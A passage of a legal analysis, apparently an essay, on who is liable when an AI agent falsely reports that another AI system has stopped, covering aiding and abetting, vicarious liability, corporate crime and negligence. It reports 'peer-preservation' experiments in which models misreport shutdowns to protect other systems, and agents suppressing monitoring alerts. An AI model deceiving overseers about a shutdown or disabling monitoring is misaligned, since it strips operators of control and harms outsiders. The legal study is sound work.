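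Doing nothing, as in the ignored-alert variant, is rarely enough to make someone guilty. But Coco thinks a user who has a duty to stop an AI system and deliberately lets it go on causing unlawful harm may be guilty by omission. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who fails to prevent an offence is an accomplice only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and wanted it to happen. P's duty to stop B probably comes from its contract with Q, which a criminal court may not accept as a duty to protect V. And staff who ignored an alert out of laziness would not have wanted the offence to happen.

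The innocent-agent doctrine allows a court to convict a guilty person who did not physically commit the crime, so it does not apply to the basic example, which has no guilty person.

### Civil aiding and abetting

V may do better in a civil court, where liability for aiding a wrong has traditionally required only knowledge of it. Under section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American civil law that courts often follow, a person is liable for another's wrong if they know that the other's conduct "constitutes a breach of duty" and give substantial assistance or encouragement.

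The best-known application is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Bernard Welch, a professional burglar, killed a doctor who surprised him during a break-in. Linda Hamilton lived with Welch and kept the accounts for his trade in stolen goods. She was not at the burglary and had not planned any violence, but the federal appeals court in Washington held her liable for the death. Liability required that Welch commit a wrongful act, that Hamilton be generally aware of her part in an unlawful activity, and that she knowingly give him substantial help. To decide whether help is substantial, the court considered six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, her state of mind, and how long she helped.

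Some of these factors look bad for P, since B could not have run without P's servers and the help lasted three days. But P believed that B had stopped, so it was not knowingly assisting anything. V would also have to name a wrongdoer whom P assisted. B cannot commit a civil wrong or a crime, so the wrongdoer would have to be Q. Q may have run B carelessly, but P did not know that either. The ignored-alert variant is better for V because P's staff then know that B is active. If they also know what B is doing to V, and that Q is at fault for it, a claim under § 876(b) becomes plausible.

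Three recent Supreme Court decisions have made this kind of claim harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under federal antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". Running a general service and failing to keep bad users off it did not qualify.

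*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) came out the same way. Mexico alleged that American gun makers had aided dealers who sold weapons illegally to traffickers. A statute barred most such suits against the makers, but Mexico could proceed by showing that they had aided violations of gun laws. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. The complaint described companies that supplied the whole market and were indifferent to where some of the guns ended up. It did not identify particular illegal sales that the companies had joined in and wanted to succeed.

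The third decision, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), is a copyright case. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers whom copyright owners had repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and a jury awarded the owners $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, and that owners can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

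All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two disagreed with the reasoning. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that the majority "unnecessarily limits secondary liability". In her view, the Court's earlier copyright cases had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting. She agreed that Cox had lacked the necessary intent. On SCOTUSblog's reading, her opinion leaves open a claim against a provider that takes affirmative steps to encourage infringement.

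None of these decisions strictly governs V's claim, because each interprets a federal statute or, in *Cox*, the judge-made rules that accompany one, and V would probably sue under state common law. In a brief filed in *Cox*, Boyden (2025) argued that ordinary civil aiding and abetting requires knowledge and substantial assistance, and that copyright should use the same standard. The Court declined to adopt that standard for copyright but did not abolish it elsewhere, so V could still rely on § 876(b) in a state that follows it. The companies would cite *Taamneh* in response, which carries the most weight of the three because the Court drew on *Halberstam* and the common law in deciding it.

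### A developer that knew

Suppose X's own tests had shown, before release, that A sometimes misreports the shutdown of another AI system, and X sold A anyway. The peer-preservation experiments make this scenario realistic. V's lawyers would want to call X an aider.

Under the recent decisions, they would probably fail. X knew that A might one day help some system keep running, but did not know about B, V or the three days. X had even less specific knowledge than Cox, which had received notices about particular subscribers. X also sold the same product to everyone, mostly for lawful server management, and did not want shutdowns to fail.

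Just Security compares two criminal cases to show what affects liability for aiding and abetting. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that their sales were illegal. It gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Three of its officers were convicted at trial and two others pleaded guilty. Just Security attributes the difference to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had built its business around them.

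X is much closer to FedEx. It would be more like Backpage if it trained A to give false shutdown reports, advertised it to customers who wanted to defy regulators, or helped one of them keep a system running against a court order. In the same-developer variant, X has more opportunity to learn how its two systems behave together, but that doesn't establish intent either.

Federal prosecutors have also signalled restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, though he described the law as technology-neutral. The speech does not bind later prosecutors, but it is consistent with the case law.

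A developer that ignored warnings might instead be guilty of its own crime, not as an accomplice. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case that Just Security discusses, a woman kept two large dogs that had been involved in about 30 incidents. She ignored advice to muzzle them, and they killed a neighbour. The prosecution had to prove that she knew she was endangering life, but not that she wanted the death. However, charges of this kind usually depend on death or physical injury, and V has lost money. They are also hard to prove. When Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto car, the jury acquitted the company.

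The aiding theory has a more basic problem. Cox's subscribers and the pharmacies that used FedEx were independent parties who made their own choices, whereas A is X's own product. V is really complaining that X sold something unsafe, which V can do without proving that X took part in anyone else's wrong.

### Proposals to fill the gap

Krook argues that cases like this leave a "responsibility gap", in which a crime seems to have occurred but nobody is liable. He works through five scenarios: an AI agent that exceeds a lawful instruction, a criminal user, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of AI agents. In each, he asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and any humans the agent hires would be liable. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds that the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while the other ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence.

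The count overstates the gap because five of the nine entries are for the AI agent itself, which can never be liable. A more useful measure would be how often every human escapes liability at once, which depends mostly on what the humans knew. Still, the team scenario is close to the example. Krook argues that a user who starts a long chain of AI agents may intend nothing criminal, and that developers can say they could not foresee how so many systems would interact, especially when different companies made them. The second argument would be harder for X and Y to make, because A and B are only two systems and their developers have published research to read.

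Krook proposes new offences, one of which would punish users who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, but nobody did so in the example. Another would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent or carelessness. This offence might apply to P or Q if it becomes common knowledge that AI agents protect one another. But courts would also have to convict an operator who had taken every sensible precaution, which is hard to justify for anything more serious than a regulatory offence punished by a fine.

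Mukherjee and Chang would keep the existing offences and improve the evidence used to prove them. Under their "operational agency" framework, a court would treat an AI system's goal-directedness as evidence of what the people who made and used it intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, and weight each link by its contribution to the harm.

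Lawyers would establish the goal by looking at what developers had rewarded in training and what data they had used to adjust the model. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection would be evidence that its maker intended infringement. Telling a system to maximise user engagement regardless of the consequences would instead suggest recklessness or negligence. Mukherjee and Chang's antitrust example is RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The US government alleged that the software replaced competition with coordination, and Mukherjee and Chang treat that alleged purpose as evidence against the company that designed the software.

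The framework works less well on A. If X's records showed that it rewarded A for keeping servers online, and did not mention other AI systems, they would contain no sign that X wanted B to escape. If X had penalised every interruption, including shutdowns that customers had ordered, the records would be evidence of a careless design, but not of a wish to help B. A's log might reveal more. If A had written before earlier shutdowns that it was about to misreport them, Mukherjee and Chang would say that X should have known of the risk. That would support a negligence claim, but an accomplice must have actual knowledge and intent. Their framework would therefore help V to prove carelessness more than it would help anyone to prove complicity.

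Critics can also object to inferring X's intent from A's conduct. Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the "encoded, operational will" of its creators. That description fits when a company designs software to fix prices, but it fits poorly when an AI agent does something that nobody asked for, as the models did in the peer-preservation experiments. Inferring X's intent from A's conduct in such a case would mean assuming that A did what X wanted, when the complaint is that it did not.

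Mukherjee and Chang partly answer the charge of unfairness. They do not claim that the system has a mind or that its goal automatically becomes its maker's. Courts already infer people's intentions from objective evidence such as company policies, and training records are similar evidence. Under their framework, developers are not at fault if they could not reasonably have predicted the behaviour and had not built weak safeguards. They acknowledge that new behaviours may be difficult to trace to any design choice, so some harms would still have no culprit.

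In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate the question of whether an AI system has legal status from the question of how the law should attribute its conduct. Under their approach, a court could weigh a set of factors and treat the conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without calling the system a person. They rely partly on experiments in which AI agents held on to goals and developed their own strategies.

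Under this approach, a court hearing V's civil case could treat B as the missing wrongdoer and its conduct as an intentional wrong. V would still have to show that P or X knew about it and helped. If the court also attributed A's apparent intent to P, P would be liable for A's conduct regardless of what P's staff knew, which is no longer aiding and abetting. In a criminal case, attributing intent this way would mean convicting people for a state of mind that no human had. A legislature might choose to allow that for companies, but a court should not do it by interpretation.

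A different solution is to stop looking for intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so rules that depend on intention could immunise the use of AI. They would apply objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects, regardless of intent. They stress that the AI program is not the responsible party, so the standards would apply to the people and companies behind it.

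For V, this is the most useful of the proposals. A court could ask whether a sensible hosting company would have confirmed B's shutdown without relying on A's report, and whether a sensible developer would have sold A after seeing the test results. Neither question depends on what A or B "wanted", and V would not need to identify a principal offender. The drawback is that a company that deliberately kept a dangerous system running could look much like one that forgot to check. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent for the deliberate company to be treated more severely, and V would usually have to prove something worse than carelessness to win punitive damages.

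## Vicarious liability for what an AI agent does

If a human technician at P had made A's false report, V might be able to sue P without showing that P's managers did anything wrong. An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. American lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is the most common form of vicarious liability, which is liability for another person's wrong because of one's relationship to them. Under this rule, V would not have to prove what P's staff knew, which is the point on which the aiding claim fails.

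The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which American courts often follow, says in § 1.01 that any legal agency requires control by the principal and the consent of both sides. Under § 7.07, a legal agent is an employee if the principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. An independent contractor chooses its own methods, so its client is generally not liable for its wrongs.

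Next, the employee must have committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud, because section 2.04 makes employers liable only for their employees' torts. Finally, the employee must have acted within the scope of employment. That includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

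P had substantial control over A because it chose A's tasks, set A's permissions and could switch A off. But each of the three requirements assumes that the subordinate is a person.

### Can an AI agent be a legal agent?

A comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that the words "at present" leave room for change and that the drafters cited only one article in support.

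Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, defend the consensus. They argue that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and does not fear the lost pay, damages and prosecution that deter human agents from misconduct. They would use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms for engineers to design against, and they warn that treating software as a person could help companies escape responsibility. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer he could get a discount, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

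*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists four misconceptions: that a user's AI agent is the user's legal agent, that it is more loyal than a human, that agency law would make it loyal, and that it owes the duties a human agent owes. Its main objection is that too many parties shape an AI agent's behaviour for it to be loyal to one of them. These parties include the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer and the user. The developer's instructions can also override the user's. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling a legal agent work badly on software because pay does not motivate it, penalties do not deter it, and it works too fast for people to monitor easily.

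These are good reasons to doubt that agency law could make A behave, but V wants P to pay, and an employer's liability has never depended on the employee's loyalty or fear of punishment. Victims often sue the employer because the employee has no money. The threat of liability would also give P a reason to test A, limit its permissions or stop relying on its reports.

Some scholars would therefore extend the doctrine by analogy. Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposed treating the AI system as the subordinate and the people behind it as the principal. Mihailis Diamantis (2023), in *Employed Algorithms*, would treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. P meets both conditions. Diamantis worried that companies could otherwise reduce their liability by replacing staff with software. In the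 example, P would be liable for a technician's careless report even if it had supervised the technician well, but it might owe nothing for the same report by A. Baker McKenzie (2026), in *United States legal accountability for AI agents*, also sees vicarious liability as tending toward the same result as California's ban on using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Kolt quotes Matthew Scherer, who observes that agency law already allows for legal agents who act directly against their instructions. Kolt also quotes Simon Chesterman's reply that the analogy between AI systems and legal agents stops being useful when it matters most, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's authority, and the hardest AI cases involve systems acting beyond anyone's direction. Chesterman's point is stronger for contracts, where authority decides whether the principal is bound, than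 for torts, where an employer can be liable for conduct it never authorised.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

The American rule's requirement of a tort is harder to meet, because A has no legal duties and so cannot breach one. Shoosmiths found the same difficulty in English law.

V could cite older cases about immunity. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), a man driving for his employer injured his wife. She could not sue her husband under the law of the time, but New York's highest court let her sue his employer. V could argue that A is likewise a subordinate whom nobody can sue. However, the husband had broken a duty to drive carefully and was only immune from the lawsuit, whereas A owed no duty.

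Gervais and Nay propose attributing intent to AI systems, but this does not easily fill the gap. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they rely on a comparison with corporations. However, a corporation's intent normally comes from its staff, and nobody at P had the intent that A's conduct suggests.

A more modest solution, and the one Diamantis's proposal uses, is to ask whether A's conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done the same thing. Judges and juries already know how to assess a technician's false report. V would still have to show that the technician would have committed a tort against V. A's report went to P and Q, and misleading one's employer and its customer is not automatically a tort against a stranger.

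A court could also treat A's acts as P's own instead of treating A as P's employee. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes AI agents as tools whose actions the law attributes to their owners. On this view, V would not need to show that anyone besides P did wrong, but would lose the main advantage of vicarious liability, which is that P can be liable without being at fault. P would have made a false report that it believed to be true, so V would have to prove that P was careless or find a rule that imposes liability without fault.

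### Was A doing its job?

If a court did treat A as an employee who had committed a tort, P would argue that helping B was not part of A's job. Under § 7.07, whether that argument succeeds depends partly on what A was trying to achieve.

If A misread a status message, it was doing assigned work badly, which is within the scope of employment. If it left B running to protect a customer's data, it disobeyed an order but may still have been serving P's business. Disobedience alone does not excuse an employer. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Co.* (1862), an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who blocked a rival's bus against company orders. But if A was protecting B for B's sake, it was helping another company's software against the wishes of both P and Q. A technician who did that for a friend would be serving the friend, not the employer, so the purpose test favours P.

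V would reply that reporting on the shutdown was part of A's assigned work, whatever A's reason for getting it wrong. *Agents Aren't Agents* cites *Quick v. Peoples Bank* (1993) for the rule that an employer is liable when an employee lies to customers to win their business, because talking to customers is part of the job. But such an employee is trying to make money for the employer. A's report may have earned P three more days of fees, though nothing suggests that A intended this.

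The test is also difficult to apply to software. An AI agent's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of its motives, yet P's liability for $10 million could depend on a few lines in A's log. *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests that it is more natural to treat every deviation as within scope, which would avoid the inquiry into motive. Its argument is that courts use personal motives to identify conduct outside the job, and AI agents rarely put their own interests ahead of their provider's. Peer-preservation complicates this argument, because a model that protects another model may be serving neither itself nor its provider.

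Some courts ask instead whether the harm was a typical risk of the employer's business. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of the floating drydock where it was being repaired, causing flooding that damaged the dock and the ship. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable. It reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim accidents that are "characteristic of its activities", and that drunken sailors were a familiar risk of running ships. It would not have held the government liable if the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking.

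This test is much better for V. P used an AI agent to manage other AI systems and stop them when necessary. A false shutdown report is a risk of that activity, and it occurred on P's servers during A's ordinary work. A's conduct is therefore closer to the accident at the dock than to a fire in the bar. V would not have to prove that P should have taken precautions against a false report, because the *Bushey* court distinguished this kind of foreseeability from the kind that negligence requires. The peer-preservation experiments support V's argument, but a judge might want evidence from real hosting companies before calling the risk characteristic.

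The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), where an employee had abused children at a residential home. The court asked whether the employer had materially increased the risk, for instance by giving the employee power over the victims. P gave A power over the shutdown and relied on what A reported. But the children in *Bazley* lived in the employer's care, whereas V had no dealings with P.

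English courts now put less weight on risk. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which the supermarket had given him to pass to its auditors. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. The court confirmed in 2023 that the wrong must be closely connected with the wrongdoer's authorised activities. A's false report is more closely connected with its assigned task than the leak was with the employee's, but V's claim would probably still fail in England because there is no human wrongdoer.

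### Yao's classification

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would decide these cases from the interaction log. Yao distinguishes pure tool use, where a human directs each step, from collaborative planning, where the human and the AI agent divide the choice of goals and means. The third category is autonomous drift, where the AI agent changes its subgoals or course of action without checking with the user. Yao compares drift to a frolic, the legal term for an employee's substantial departure from the job for personal reasons. An employer is not vicariously liable for what an employee does on a frolic, but remains liable during a minor deviation, called a detour.

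To classify a harmful step, a court would check the log for four things:

- whether a human had set an overall objective
- whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that objective to the step
- whether the step was within the AI agent's permissions
- whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as affecting outsiders, without confirmation

Yao gives the example of a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man had not authorised the payment, but Yao does not call this drift because the payment was a means to the man's goal. A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm unprompted has drifted, because it has adopted a new goal.

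A's log could support either classification. If A left B running to finish a backup that P had requested, that step can be traced to P's objectives. If A decided that B ought to survive, it had adopted an aim of its own. Under Yao's approach, P would then no longer be vicariously liable, and X would be strictly liable for a defective design because A lacked a mechanism that made it check its course of action with a human.

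P might escape vicarious liability even without drift. Yao compares an AI agent that chooses its own means to an independent contractor, and would hold the developer or deployer that failed to constrain the agent liable for dangerous means. The comparison seems wrong for P, because Section 7.07 depends on the right to control the work, and P could rewrite A's instructions or restrict its tools at any time, which few clients can do to a contractor. Under Yao's scheme, P could still be liable as A's deployer for giving A too much freedom.

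Another problem with the frolic comparison is that the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee, whereas V cannot sue A. If the frolic rule applied, V would lose the claim against P and have to depend on the product claim against X. The rule would also protect P most when A had strayed furthest, although P chose to put A in charge of shutdowns and holds the log that a court would use to classify A's conduct. Yao partly addresses the evidence problem by allowing courts to draw an adverse inference against a company whose logs are missing or selective.

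### Whose agent was A?

P might argue that A was working for someone else when it dealt with B. The borrowed-servant rule covers workers whom one employer lends to another. In *Standard Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1909), Standard Oil supplied a winch and its operator to a stevedore loading a ship, and the operator injured one of the stevedore's crew. Standard Oil argued that the operator had been working for the stevedore, whose men signalled to him when to raise and lower the load. The Supreme Court held that he was still Standard Oil's employee, because the company controlled his work and he followed the signals only to cooperate with the crew.

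Q's stop order was like those signals. Q used it to tell P what result it wanted, and P gave the job to A. Q could not reconfigure A or take it out of service. Helping B did not make A a worker for Q or Y, since neither company had asked for that help. P is therefore the most likely principal.

X would be a stronger candidate for vicarious liability if it ran A as a service on its own computers, with standing instructions that overrode P's. A would then resemble a worker whom X had lent to P. The English Court of Appeal accepted in *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005) that two employers who share control can both be vicariously liable. If X sold A to P, X's position would be more like that of a college that trained one of P's employees.

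A company that supplies an AI system might itself be a legal agent, which avoids the problem of personhood. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform, and every employer rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that he sued Workday in 2023 as the employers' "agent" under three federal discrimination laws. A court allowed the case to proceed in July 2024, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. Those laws expressly cover an employer's agents, so the case is of little help with ordinary tort claims. But it raises the possibility that P was Q's legal agent for the shutdown.

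If so, A might look like a subagent, which § 3.15 defines as a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that AI agents are not subagents, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above those of the company that appointed it. It concludes that the service provider has to be the legal agent and take full responsibility for its AI. On either view, Q could hold P responsible for A. This helps V little, because Q probably did not control P's methods and so would not be vicariously liable for P's wrongs.

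V could also try to hold Q responsible for B, which Q deployed and which directly caused the loss. Q would argue that it had dismissed B by ordering the shutdown. Under § 3.10, however, a principal's decision to revoke a legal agent's authority takes effect only when the legal agent has notice of it, and B may never have received the order. If B was still doing the work Q had assigned, the analogy with employment favours V. This would be harsh on Q, which tried to stop B, but vicarious liability does not depend on fault.

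### Delegation that no human chose

In the example, P and Q at least chose to do business with each other. Suppose instead that A cannot stop B and hires another AI agent through an online marketplace. That agent belongs to a fifth company, R, which nobody at P has heard of. The agent falsely confirms to A that B has stopped.

Kolt explains that a legal agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency and it cannot reach the principal. P may have consented by giving A a budget and access to the marketplace. If P did not consent, a human in A's place would be responsible for delegating the task without permission. A cannot be held responsible, so a court would have to hold P responsible for the delegation or leave nobody responsible. Holding P responsible makes more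 sense, because P could have prevented A from hiring anyone.

AI agents can also work together without one hiring the other. In one of the Casualty Actuarial Society's scenarios, two AI agents on the social platform Moltbook coordinate a task, and one reveals its host's working patterns and client engagements. Neither is obviously the other's subordinate. Kolt doubts that agency law can fully resolve such cases. A court could start by holding each deployer responsible for its own AI agent, since each controls that agent even if nobody controls how the two work together. R would then be responsible for the false confirmation, and P for A's decision to rely on it.

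### Corporate criminal liability

Federal courts also use respondeat superior to convict companies of crimes. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), railroad managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction, treating the managers' acts and intent as the company's because they had used the authority it gave them. Federal courts now generally require that an employee committed the crime within the scope of employment and at least partly to benefit the company. An employee can act within that scope even when breaking company policy.

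P could therefore be guilty if its staff covered up A's conduct. A court could convict both P and an employee who falsified the logs to spare P a federal penalty, but P would have a defence if the employee acted only to save their own job.

In the basic example, no employee at P had a guilty state of mind, so a prosecutor might try to combine what several of them knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved this instruction. Under this approach, if one employee at P knew that A had misreported earlier shutdowns and another knew that a regulator had ordered B's shutdown, P knew both facts.

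However, a court cannot establish a company's intent by combining the states of mind of people who each lacked that intent. In *Bank of New England*, the prosecution still had to prove that the bank had acted wilfully, and the appeals court relied partly on evidence that the bank was indifferent to its reporting duties. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to use collective knowledge to prove a company's guilty state of mind, even in a civil fraud case. If P's employees each knew an innocent fact and all believed that B had stopped, none of them intended to mislead the regulator, so P did not intend to either.

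The law attributes an employee's intent to the company, but A is not an employee. That makes it harder for a prosecutor to use A's log to prove the company's intent, even if A had written that it meant to deceive the regulator. Diamantis would change this by treating some algorithms as employees in criminal cases too. *New York Central* does not extend to algorithms, because the intent in that case belonged to the railroad's managers.

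A conviction would be even less likely in England. The traditional rule attributes to a company only the state of mind of those who direct it, usually its directors and most senior officers. A 2023 statute extended this to senior managers for economic crimes such as fraud, but not to staff such as P's server technicians, even if one of them had known everything.

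## Negligence, public nuisance and strict liability

Negligence requires neither a guilty mind nor a wrong by the software, so it avoids the problems that defeat most of the claims discussed so far. V must show that a company owed V a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused damage that the law compensates. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

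All four companies are possible defendants. Y built B, and Q ran it. X built A, the AI agent that made the false report, and P accepted that report.

### Who owed V a duty of care

Q and Y would find it hard to deny a duty if B had injured someone or damaged property. Q put B to work, and under California's general rule, cited in an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Y made B, and manufacturers have owed a duty to people other than their customers since *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which New York's highest court let a driver sue a carmaker although he had bought the car from a dealer.

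P and X have a better argument. B was not their system, so they could say that they merely failed to protect V from someone else's software. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company failed to maintain the pressure in a city's hydrants during a fire, and a warehouse burned down. The same New York court held that the company owed the warehouse's owner nothing, because it had only withheld a benefit.

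V can answer that P did more than withhold help. P ran B on its own servers, and its assurance that B had stopped gave Q a reason not to investigate further. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a company that takes on a task it should recognise as necessary to protect outsiders can be liable to them if it does the task carelessly and somebody relied on the company to do it. But that section covers only physical harm.

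X is one step further from the harm, and would argue that its duty covers harm done by A, not by every system A manages. That argument is weaker if X sold A as a tool for stopping other AI systems, because a system that keeps running is then the danger that a fault in A creates. A company that makes a faulty gas valve is likewise not excused because another company supplied the gas. X's argument is stronger if it sold A as a general assistant and P decided to put it in charge of shutdowns.

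Courts also disagree about how far V must prove foreseeability at this stage. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes three approaches. Oregon's courts in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow strong policy reasons to displace it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge there could dismiss a claim against X before it reached a jury, on the ground that nobody could have predicted this particular failure.

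Abungu, a research affiliate of the Institute for Law and AI, proposes relaxing the test for whether a developer owes a duty of care when an autonomous AI agent injures someone. Under this proposal, courts in states like Iowa would deny a duty only for extraordinary reasons, such as national security. Courts in states like New York would treat any personal injury that results from an AI agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

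The justification is that developers chose performance over designs that people can understand, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. This is persuasive where a developer had a real alternative. X probably could not have built an equally capable A whose behaviour it fully understood, so its real choice may have been whether to sell A at all.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage because nobody can take precautions against a harm they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, and that giving injured people access to a jury is worthwhile in itself.

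The proposal would not help V, because Abungu limits it to personal injury and V has lost money. If B had disrupted a hospital's operating schedule and a patient had died, the patient's family could use the proposal against Y. They could also try it against X, since A's misbehaviour contributed to the death, although Abungu's examples involve one AI agent acting alone.

### The cost of being careful

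A jury decides whether a company was careless by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under his formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss it would cause.

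Suppose P could pay $200,000 a year for a separate system to confirm every shutdown, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 4% to 1%.

| Yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 4% × $10 million = $400,000 | 1% × $10 million = $100,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $300,000 |

The safeguard prevents $300,000 of expected loss for $200,000, so P is careless if it does without it.

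P's lawyers would dispute the 4%. V's expert might have reached it by finding that P orders 200 shutdowns a year, that A misreports one in 100 of them, and that one in 50 of the systems left running goes on to cause a loss of this size. P's logs could establish the first two figures, but the third is close to a guess. If the third were really one in 150, the same safeguard would prevent only $100,000 of expected loss a year, and P could reasonably decline to buy it. P would still have to explain why it did not use a cheaper safeguard. If an employee could confirm each shutdown just as reliably for $100, a year's checks would cost $20,000.

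The sums are larger for X because it has many customers. If 100 hosting firms used A and each faced the same risk as P, correcting A to cut the risk from 4% to 1% would prevent $30 million of expected loss a year.

Such a correction may not exist, though, because the researchers who documented peer-preservation could not explain it. V could use their findings to help show that X should have expected the problem, but X could use them to argue that no developer knew how to remove it. V would have to point to something else X could have done, such as telling customers not to rely on A's reports or building a check that did not depend on the model.

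X could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors did no better, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied them at the time.

Q's position depends on what it could see. A customer can normally trust its hosting company's report that a program has stopped. But if B kept sending Q daily summaries of its work for those three days, Q should have noticed that B was still running.

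V may struggle to find an independent expert to explain what X should have done. Ramakrishnan notes that much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies, and that outside specialists often have professional or financial ties to them. Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, courts already allow juries to infer carelessness from some accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it. Ramakrishnan would extend this to AI models that clearly malfunction, for instance by violating a concrete safety expectation held by users or outsiders. A false shutdown report seems to be such a malfunction. The jury could then find against X without further evidence of carelessness, but would not have to. That seems fair as long as X can show what it did to prevent the failure, because even a careful developer may be unable to eliminate such failures.

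### What the companies should have expected

A jury must judge a company by what it knew or should have known at the time, so it matters when X sold A. A developer that sold an AI agent in 2024 could say it had little reason to expect peer-preservation, but one selling in late 2026, after the experiments and the Hugging Face break-in, could not. California's attorney general has also pointed to OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that AI agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company in P's position should conclude that the absence of an alert does not prove a system has stopped.

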